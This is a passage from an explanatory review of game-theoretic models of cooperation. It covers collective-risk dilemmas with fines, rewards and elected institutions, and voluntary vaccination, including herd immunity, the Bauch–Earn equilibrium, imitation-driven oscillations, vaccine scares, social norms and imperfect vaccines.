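Plentiful resources can undermine cooperation too. *Excessive abundance of common resources deters social responsibility* (Chen and Perc, 2014) simulates players on a lattice who belong to overlapping groups of five. Each group has a pool that pays every member up to 10 units per round, and each cooperator puts 1 unit back, which grows by a factor α. Cooperators did best at intermediate values of α.

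This is because α determines how many cooperators it takes to refill the pool. At α = 1, even five cooperators return only 5 of the 50 units that a full payment takes out, so the pool empties. At α = 10, five cooperators return exactly 50, so a group with any defectors runs down its pool. At α = 20, three cooperators are enough, and defectors can survive beside them. At still higher values, defectors took over and the pool then ran dry. A large initial stock had the same effect, because defectors could live off it long after nearby cooperators had disappeared. Chen and Perc warn that the result may not hold in well-mixed populations, where cooperators cannot form clusters.

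### Paying to learn the risk

In these models, a change in risk affects behaviour only by changing the payoffs that determine which strategies players copy. In the model by Zhou and colleagues, adaptive players instead give up some payoff to learn the risk before they act. They were most likely to take over with a tolerance of about 0.5.

The pivotal probability p may explain this. Contributing raises a player's average payoff only if the risk r satisfies r·p > c, so the best tolerance is c/p. When players don't know the risk and its average is 0.5, the population is at equilibrium where 0.5p = c, and the best tolerance there is 0.5.

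By the same reasoning, if the other players ignore the risk, information about it is worth at most a quarter of the cost of contributing, or 0.025 in this game. This fits the finding that adaptive players had an advantage only when the cost of observation was low. For most combinations of tolerance and observation cost, they took over less often than they would have by chance alone.

Lowering the cost of observation increased cooperation when the tolerance was below 0.5, because adaptive players usually contributed. When the tolerance was above 0.5, lowering the cost reduced cooperation, because adaptive players usually defected and replaced players who always contributed.

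### What depends on the form of the feedback

Liu and colleagues also tried a version in which the risk rises sharply when the share of cooperators is below a level T and falls sharply when it is above T. They found the same kinds of outcome and concluded that the form of the feedback matters little. Their conclusion holds for a broad class of models. If the change in risk depends only on the share of cooperators, with the risk rising below some share and falling above it, the rest point is at that share. It is stable if that share is above (M − 1)/(N − 1), however steep the response is.

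The direction of the feedback matters much more. In the model by Jiang and colleagues, cooperation makes synergy less likely. If it made synergy more likely, the rest point with a mix of groups could never be stable, the cycles around it would disappear, and small advantages would grow. Applying either result requires knowing whether success makes the next contribution more or less valuable. Both are plausible for climate policy, because success lowers the remaining danger but also makes clean technology cheaper.

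For threshold goods that need at least two contributors, the most robust result is that full defection is stable. No change in the risk helps a lone contributor, and a lower cost reduces their loss but doesn't remove it. Full defection becomes unstable only if the first contributor gains from contributing.

### Fines and rewards

Fining every defector an amount f adds f to each gain from switching, and so does rewarding every cooperator with f:

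g(x) = r·p(x) − c + f

In the standard game with r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a fine of 0.05 lowers the barrier from 20% to 12% and raises the coexistence point from 63% to 74%, just as doubling the risk would. If the fine f is at least c, the barrier disappears and everyone cooperates. Fines and rewards of the same size have the same effect on cooperation, although they leave people with different amounts of money.

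They differ if the budget is fixed. Suppose an outside body spends 0.12 on incentives in each group of eight.

| Cooperating co-players | Extra gain from cooperating if cooperators share a reward | Extra gain if defectors share a fine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| 7 | 0.015 | 0.120 |

A reward is strongest when few players cooperate, and a fine is strongest when few defect. If contributing costs 0.1 and the threshold is six, the reward makes a lone contributor better off, so full defection is no longer stable. But a second contributor loses 0.04, and cooperation stops rising at about 5% unless chance pushes it higher.

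### Who pays for the institution?

An institution that imposes fines must be funded. If it needs a minimum number of paying members before it can act, it is also a threshold good. Cooperators who contribute to the original good can free ride on those who pay for enforcement.

*A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) adds punishers to the collective-risk dilemma. Punishers contribute like cooperators and also pay a tax to an institution that fines defectors. The 2014 review by Pacheco and colleagues gives an example with a population of 100 in groups of four, three of whom must contribute. Contributing costs 0.1, the tax is 0.03 and the fine is 0.3. A local institution fines the defectors in one group if at least a quarter of its members are punishers. A global institution fines every defector in the population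 if at least a quarter of all players are punishers.

A global institution improved the success rate marginally at best. Local institutions improved it substantially, especially when the risk was low or the target was strict, and they lasted longer.

Much of the difference comes from the thresholds. The required quarter is one punisher in a group of four but 25 in the population. If 13% of players are punishers, a defector has a 34% chance of meeting at least one among three co-players. The expected fine is then 0.10, enough to cancel the saving from defecting at any level of risk. A global institution with the same number of punishers is below its threshold and fines no one. The advantage of local institutions may therefore be smaller in larger groups, where a quarter of the members means several punishers.

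Both kinds of institution were vulnerable to free riding. A punisher always earns 0.03 less than a cooperator in the same position, because fines reduce defectors' income but give punishers nothing. Imitation therefore steadily replaces punishers with cooperators until defectors can return. Random changes of strategy bring punishers back, which is consistent with the finding that institutions worked better when players changed their decisions more often.

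### Voting between rewards and fines

Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, let each group choose between punishing defectors and rewarding contributors. Besides cooperators and defectors, their model has punishers and rewarders, who both contribute and pay a tax of 0.03. If a group of eight has at least two taxpayers, their taxes are doubled and spent as the majority of them prefers. If most are punishers, this amount is deducted from the defectors' payoffs. If most are rewarders, it is divided among all contributors. In a tie, half goes to each use. A group needs six contributors to avoid the risk.

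Garrido and colleagues use a population of 140 and measure how high the risk must be before about half of the groups succeed, so a lower risk is better.

| Local institution | Risk at which about half of groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Fines only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Elected | 0.640 |

Rewards do better than fines because, when cooperators are rare, the same tax money is split among fewer people. Two taxpayers among six defectors can reward themselves with 0.06 each or fine each defector 0.02. In simulations that began near full defection, paths to cooperation that relied on punishers were about a fifth as common as those that relied on rewarders.

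Having both options helped, but the vote itself may not be the reason. The majority type of taxpayer always determines which tool is used, even if it doesn't suit the group, as when punishers are the majority in a group full of defectors. Some of the improvement may also come from the number of strategies. If random changes are equally likely to lead to any other strategy, they alone would make half of the population contributors in the model without institutions, two thirds with one kind of taxpayer, and three quarters with both.

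Doubling the tax money also matters, because otherwise a second taxpayer who joins a rewarder could at best break even. The doubled tax releases 0.12, which is shared among all contributors. After the tax, the second taxpayer gains 0.03 if the group has two contributors and 0.01 if it has three, and breaks even if it has four. A third taxpayer always loses. Paying for rewards is therefore worthwhile only while contributors are scarce, which helps to explain why few people pay once cooperation is established. In a population of 70 at a risk of 0.8, the cooperative state had 52 ordinary cooperators, 7 rewarders, 6 punishers and 5 defectors.

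An elected institution does not remove the full-defection trap either. The first taxpayer in a group of defectors loses both the contribution and the tax, since the institution needs two members to act. At risks below 0.5, the population of 70 was close to full defection most of the time.

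## Vaccination as a public goods game

Vaccination protects the person who gets it and also protects others by making them less likely to meet someone infectious. This second effect is a public good, because unvaccinated people benefit from it without contributing to it. Vaccinated people are therefore the cooperators, unvaccinated people are the defectors, and x is coverage, the share of people who vaccinate. As in the feedback models, the danger falls as cooperation increases, but here the way a disease spreads determines how fast the danger falls.

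### Herd immunity

Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by R0, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If a share x of the population has had a perfect vaccine, a case infects at most R0(1 − x) others. When that number is below 1, cases fail to replace themselves and the disease dies out. This happens when coverage exceeds the herd-immunity threshold,

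1 − 1/R0

The threshold is 80% for R0 = 5 and 93% for R0 = 15, an R0 within the range usually given for measles. *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model* cautions that these thresholds hold strictly only in infinite populations without random fluctuations, and that the contact network can shift them.

Below the threshold the disease persists, and in the long run each case infects exactly one other person. For that to happen, a share 1/R0 of the population must be susceptible, meaning neither vaccinated nor previously infected. If the risk of death is the same at every age, the same share of each generation goes through life with neither vaccine nor infection. Since a share x vaccinates, the remaining 1 − x − 1/R0 catch the disease. Dividing by 1 − x gives an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection:

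π(x) = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − x))

| Coverage (R0 = 5) | Risk for an unvaccinated person | Share of each generation infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% | 60% |
| 40% | 67% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 70% | 33% | 10% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% |

The first 20 percentage points of coverage lower an unvaccinated person's risk of infection by 5 points, and the last 20 before the threshold lower it by 50. Each extra vaccination reduces the total number of infections by one until it reaches zero.

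### Why selfish choices stop short of the threshold

Bauch and Earn (2004), in *Vaccination and the theory of games*, asked what coverage would result if parents considered only their own child's interests. Let s be the perceived cost of vaccination divided by the perceived cost of infection. Both costs include health risks as well as money and time. Measured in units of the cost of infection, the gain from vaccinating is

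g(x) = π(x) − s

Setting this to zero gives the coverage at which neither choice is better:

x* = 1 − 1/(R0(1 − s))

For any positive s, this is below the herd-immunity threshold. If s is at least 1 − 1/R0, nobody vaccinates.

| Relative cost s | Coverage if R0 = 5 | Coverage if R0 = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold, for comparison | 80.0% | 93.3% |

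At 77.8% coverage, 2.2% of each generation still catches the disease, and at 60% coverage 20% does. Selfish parents do not raise coverage further because each vaccination prevents one infection, but usually somebody else's. At the equilibrium, vaccination spares the recipient an infection only with probability s, so when s = 0.1, nine tenths of the benefit goes to others.

Selfish choice causes a modest loss per person. At the equilibrium, everyone bears an expected cost of s, whether they vaccinate or risk infection. If people vaccinated exactly up to the threshold, the average cost would be s(1 − 1/R0), so for R0 = 5 the equilibrium cost is a quarter higher than necessary. The disease also keeps circulating indefinitely at the equilibrium.

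Bauch and Earn conclude that when perceived vaccine risk rises, coverage tends to drop more for more contagious diseases. Their formula gives this result only for severe scares. If s rises from 0.1 to 1, coverage falls by 78 percentage points for R0 = 5 and by 93 for R0 = 15. But if s rises from 0.1 to 0.5, coverage falls by 18 points for R0 = 5 and by only 6 for R0 = 15.

### No barrier to starting

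The gain from vaccinating falls from 1 − 1/R0 − s to −s as coverage rises. If s is low enough for anyone to vaccinate, the gain changes sign once, from plus to minus, so the population reaches the same stable mixed state from any mixed starting point. For this reason, Wu, Fu and Wang (2011), in *Imperfect Vaccine Aggravates the Long-Standing Dilemma of Voluntary Vaccination*, liken the game to the snowdrift game.

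Unlike the first contributors to a step good, the first person to vaccinate benefits more than anyone who vaccinates later, because the disease is most common at the start. The public benefit grows faster as coverage approaches the threshold, which produced a barrier in earlier models. But here the public benefit goes to the unvaccinated, so its growth makes vaccinating less attractive.

The herd-immunity threshold is thus a different kind of threshold from M, the number of contributors that a step good requires, but some models combine the two. In *Exploring Voluntary Vaccinating Behaviors using Evolutionary N-person Threshold Games*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017) build their game around the herd-immunity threshold.

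### When coverage and outbreaks oscillate

The formula for x* assumes that the disease has settled at its long-run level. In 2005, Bauch let parents imitate one another while the disease was still spreading. Let S be the susceptible share of the population, I the infected share (the prevalence), m the birth and death rate, and v the rate at which people stop being infectious. The simplest form of the model is

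dS/dt = m(1 − x) − R0·v·S·I − m·S

dI/dt = R0·v·S·I − v·I

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(I − ω)

In the first equation, unvaccinated newborns join the susceptible group, and infection and death remove people from it. The second adds new infections and subtracts people who recover or die. The third is the replicator equation, in which parents judge the danger of infection by its current prevalence. The parameter ω is the prevalence at which vaccinating and not vaccinating seem equally risky, so it is higher when the vaccine seems riskier. The parameter κ sets how strongly imitation responds.

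At the mixed rest point, I = ω, S = 1/R0 and

x* = 1 − 1/R0 − vω/m

Coverage is again below the threshold. A standard stability analysis shows that this state is stable if κx* < R0·v and unstable if κx* > R0·v.

Suppose R0 = 5, an infection lasts ten days, people live for 50 years on average and x* is 60%. Then ω is about 11 infected people per 100,000. The mixed state is stable only if doubling the prevalence makes the odds of vaccinating rise by less than about 3% a year. Parents probably react faster than that. Above this limit the model has no stable state, so coverage and prevalence keep rising and falling. Near the limit, a full cycle takes about seven years.

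The swings occur because vaccinating newborns changes the number of susceptible people slowly. Parents vaccinate in response to an outbreak, and the disease becomes rare. They then stop vaccinating, but it takes years for enough susceptible children to accumulate for the next outbreak. According to *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, the 2005 model tends to produce large oscillations when the perceived risk of vaccination is high. This fits the third equation, since coverage starts to recover only once prevalence passes ω.

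*The Interplay of Public Intervention and Private Choices in Determining the Outcome* adds a public health system that informs parents about diseases and vaccines. It finds that this information always has a stabilising effect and, if strong enough, leads to universal vaccination. A simple version shows why. If information persuades non-vaccinators at a constant rate a, it adds a(1 − x) to the third equation. Once a exceeds κω, coverage rises even when there is no disease.

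Errors in decision-making can help in a similar way. *SIS Epidemic Containment under Game-theoretic Rational Learning* (2026) studies a disease that people can catch repeatedly. Under the replicator equation, people drop their precautions when the disease is absent, so for R0 between 1 and 2 it always returns. If people instead make frequent errors in their choices, some keep taking precautions even when the disease is absent, which can be enough to keep it away.

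### Two vaccine scares

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested the imitation model on two scares in England and Wales. The first was over the whooping cough (pertussis) vaccine, after media reports of alleged risks began in 1974. The second began in 1998, over a claimed link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Both times, vaccine uptake took four or five years to reach its lowest point, although news coverage was intense from the start. Imitation could explain the delay, because refusal has to spread from parent to parent.

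They did not know how the perceived risk had changed, so they tried five simple curves, such as a sudden jump followed by a steady decline. For each curve they compared the full model with three reduced versions, which lacked imitation, the influence of disease on behaviour, or both. They rated the models with a statistical score that rewarded a close fit and penalised extra parameters.

The full model scored better than the reduced versions for four of the five curves. Without imitation, coverage reacted too quickly to small changes in the disease and became erratic. But with the most flexible curve, which has five free parameters, the model that lacked both mechanisms did better in three of four comparisons. Bauch and Bhattacharyya argue that any curve with enough parameters can fit the data, and they do not use the scores to pick one true model.

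Prediction is a harder test of the model. It forecast badly when fitted to pertussis data up to 1977. Once the data included the large outbreak of 1978, it forecast coverage and outbreaks fairly well up to 1988. It also predicted small rises in coverage after each outbreak, although it placed the first rise a year early. For MMR, forecasts became useful only with data up to 2005, when coverage was already recovering. Measles was so rare until 2008 that chance strongly affected outbreaks, and the model does not account for chance.

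The best fits imply that the perceived risk of the vaccine rose 27-fold at the start of the pertussis scare and about 4-fold at the start of the MMR scare. These figures come from the model, not surveys, so any errors in how it represents the disease also affect them. The pertussis forecasts are the best evidence for the model, but they cover only one scare, and Bauch and Bhattacharyya made them after the event.

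They expected vaccine scares to become more common as more diseases approached eradication. *Social imitation dynamics of vaccination driven by vaccine effectiveness and beliefs* (2025) reports that measles is close to being endemic again in France and that whooping cough is rising quickly in North America and Europe. It treats these outbreaks as a sign of insufficient vaccination. The outbreaks do not show how much of the shortfall comes from free riding and how much from mistrust or poor access.

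### Norms can hold coverage up or down

Selfish choice cannot explain why coverage is high in many countries where vaccination is voluntary. Live Science's *How Peer Pressure Explains Vaccination Rates* reports that the mathematician Tamer Oraby and co-workers set out to explain this and found the answer in peer pressure. A simple way to model such pressure is to add a term that favours whatever most people do:

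g(x) = π(x) − s + δ(2x − 1)

where δ is the strength of the norm. The table compares the stable outcomes for R0 = 5, with infection risk always at its long-run level.

| Relative cost s | No norm | Norm of strength δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78% vaccinate | All vaccinate |
| 0.3 | 71% | All vaccinate if x starts above 88%, otherwise 78% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 70% if x starts above 18%, otherwise nobody |
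| 0.65 | 43% | Nobody |

With a norm, coverage can exceed the herd-immunity threshold, but it can also collapse. Suppose a scare raises s from 0.1 to 0.65. Without the norm, coverage falls from 78% to 43% and returns to 78% when the scare ends. With the norm, it falls from 100% to zero. If s then drops to 0.5, coverage stays at zero, even though 70% would also be stable. It starts to recover only when s is below 0.4, and at s = 0.3 it stops at 78%, although it would have stayed at 100% at that s without the scare. Bauch and Earn warned that it would be hard to restore coverage after a scare, and norms make it harder than in their model.

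*Modeling Epidemic Dynamics of Mutant Strains with Evolutionary Game-based Vaccination Behavior* (2026) finds a similar abrupt change in simulations. In groups that perceived little risk and had a strong tendency to conform, almost nobody vaccinated when the cost parameter was above 0.3. Just below that value, coverage rose sharply and approached 100%.

A mandate can push vaccination coverage past a barrier, after which the mandate no longer needs enforcement. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* describes this possibility, but in its model fewer people are willing to vaccinate when the law requires it than when the government only recommends it. A mandate that fails to push coverage past the barrier could therefore leave fewer people willing to vaccinate than a recommendation would have.

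Some evidence suggests that norms matter. In the survey *Parent–Child Vaccination Concordance and Its Relationship to Child Age, Parent Age*, parents who had refused a vaccine for themselves were at least three times as likely to vaccinate their child if they thought that their friends or the child's friends were vaccinating. But this could also be because parents choose friends who share their views.

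### Vaccines that do not always work

A vaccine can fail in two ways. An all-or-nothing vaccine protects some recipients fully and others not at all. A leaky vaccine partially protects every recipient by making each exposure less likely to cause infection.

Wu and colleagues analysed the first kind. If the vaccine works in a share e of recipients, the effective coverage is ex, and the gain from vaccinating is

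g(x) = e·π(ex) − s

This still falls as coverage rises, so there is again only one stable state. However, uptake does not simply increase with vaccine quality.

| Share of recipients protected (R0 = 5) | Uptake if s = 0.1 | Effective coverage | Uptake if s = 0.5 | Effective coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 43% | 30% |
| 80% | 96% | 77% | 58% | 47% |
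| 90% | 86% | 77% | 61% | 55% |
| 100% | 78% | 78% | 60% | 60% |

A better vaccine protects its recipients more reliably but also makes the disease rarer, which helps the unvaccinated. Beyond some level of quality, the second effect outweighs the first and uptake falls. Wu and colleagues point out that the lower uptake is not a concern, because effective coverage keeps rising and fewer people fall ill.

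*Imperfect vaccine can yield multiple Nash equilibria in vaccination games* (Augsburger, Galanthay and colleagues, 2023) extends Bauch and Earn's model to leaky vaccines and shows that they can produce two stable outcomes. Suppose R0 = 5, s = 0.4 and the vaccine lowers the chance of infection at each exposure by 82%. If nobody vaccinates, the disease is so common that a vaccinated person would eventually catch it with probability 42%, and an unvaccinated person with probability 80%. The difference of 38 points is too small to justify a cost of 0.4. At 57% coverage there are fewer exposures, and the risks fall to 30% and 70%. The difference is now just over 40 points, so vaccinating is worthwhile. The population ends with no vaccination if coverage starts below 39%, and with 69% coverage if it starts above.

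In this example, two outcomes are stable only when the cost s is between 0.38 and 0.40. With R0 = 15 and an effectiveness of 97%, the figure Augsburger and colleagues cite for MMR against measles, the range is only somewhat wider, from 0.64 to 0.70. Such a barrier therefore matters mainly during a scare, when people think the vaccine is nearly as bad as the disease. If R0 is below about 2.62, a leaky vaccine good enough to eliminate the disease never creates this barrier.

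Augsburger and colleagues expect all-or-nothing vaccines to have several equilibria as well. The formula of Wu and colleagues rules that out for vaccination at birth, because the gain from vaccinating can only fall as coverage rises. *Bistability of Evolutionary Stable Vaccination Strategies in the Reinfection SIRI Model* finds three equilibria, two of them stable, when recovered people can catch the disease again.

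### Neighbours and networks

In *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*, Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011) simulated people who decide whether to get vaccinated by comparing their own experience with that of others. In a well-mixed population, coverage fell as people became better at copying successful choices, eventually dropping below the level rational selfish individuals would choose. Unvaccinated people who happen to stay healthy look successful because they avoided both infection and the burden of vaccination, so others copy them without seeing the risk they took.

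On a network, coverage was high as long as the cost of vaccination was low, but it fell sharply once the cost passed a critical level. At low cost, a few vaccinated neighbours can surround an outbreak, and the people inside it see the consequences of refusing the vaccine. At higher cost, groups of unvaccinated people become connected and the disease can spread between them. A report on the work in R&D World quotes Rosenbloom's view that "a population of self-interested people can defeat an epidemic" and says that the spread of vaccine avoidance through social networks can make an epidemic four times as large.

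Recent models include people's responses to several neighbours at once. *Evolutionary vaccination dynamics under higher-order reinforcement pressure* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who interact in groups of three and copy a choice more readily if others support it. Clusters of vaccinated people then form barriers to infection. A little reinforcement raised coverage, but too much lowered it, because people adapted too slowly and refusal could spread again. According to the abstract, the best reinforcement strength is about 0.5, but values above 0.1 reduce uptake, so one of these figures must be wrong.

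Average coverage can also hide differences in risk. In the model in *Regret, uncertainty, and bounded rationality in norm-driven decisions* (2026), epidemics were smaller when agents remembered more past outcomes, and social norms reduced them further. In both cases average coverage sometimes barely changed, and the benefit came from steadier choices and fewer clusters of unprotected people.

### Vaccination games in the laboratory

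In *Herd immunity and a vaccination game*, Lim and Zhang (2020) had participants choose whether to pay for a vaccination. If too few paid, an epidemic threatened those who had not. Voluntary vaccination was enough to reach herd immunity. Lim and Zhang attribute this partly to the shape of the risk curve, which falls slowly at first as coverage rises. For R0 = 5, an unvaccinated person still faces a 67% risk of infection at 40% coverage, so people have a strong reason to vaccinate until coverage is close to the threshold.

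Group size probably matters too. Bauch and Earn's result assumes that one person's choice does not change the epidemic, which is false in a laboratory group. In a group of ten with R0 = 5, eight vaccinations are enough for herd immunity. If one of the eight drops out, coverage falls to 70% and the same formula puts that person's risk at 33%, so they will vaccinate whenever s is below 0.33. In a group of 100, they will do so only if s is below 0.05, and in a group of 1,000 only if it is below 0.005. Herd immunity in a small group therefore does not show that a country would reach it.

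In 2012, Chapman and co-workers ran a game modelled on influenza, in which "young" players contributed more to herd immunity and "elderly" players suffered more from infection. When the experimenters paid players for their own points, more elderly than young players vaccinated, as self-interest predicts. When they paid players for the group's total, more young than elderly players vaccinated, which is better for the group. The participants seem to have understood how vaccination protects others, but they acted on this mainly when their pay depended on the group's total.

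### People who care about others or misjudge the risk

Real parents are neither purely selfish nor well informed. The model does not require accurate beliefs, because s compares perceived costs, so a scare raises s. Parents also do not all need to share the same beliefs. *Evolving public perceptions and stability in vaccine uptake* finds that when opinions about the costs vary, self-interest can lead to anything from no vaccination to universal vaccination, and coverage oscillates less than when everyone perceives the same risk.

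Concern for others is a more serious challenge, because a small amount is enough to change the result. Each vaccination below the threshold prevents one infection in the long run, the vaccinated person's own with probability π(x) and somebody else's otherwise. If people give the costs of others a weight a between 0 and 1, the gain from vaccinating becomes

g(x) = π(x) + a(1 − π(x)) − s

Coverage reaches the herd-immunity threshold if a is at least s. At s = 0.1, this requires people to care only a tenth as much about strangers as about themselves. At s = 0.5, that level of concern raises coverage from 60% to just 64%. Altruism can therefore sustain coverage while a vaccine seems safe, but it does little to maintain coverage during a scare.

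Once coverage passes the threshold, another vaccination prevents no infections in the model, so neither selfishness nor altruism explains higher coverage. Norms, mandates, or people not knowing that the risk has gone can explain it.

Observing coverage below the threshold is a weak test of any of these accounts because, for a known R0, some value of s reproduces any such figure exactly, and so do other combinations of s and a. Testing the selfish model requires measuring people's beliefs separately. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suggest asking people about the perceived risk soon after a scare begins, which would improve the forecasts and make it easier to tell when the model is wrong.
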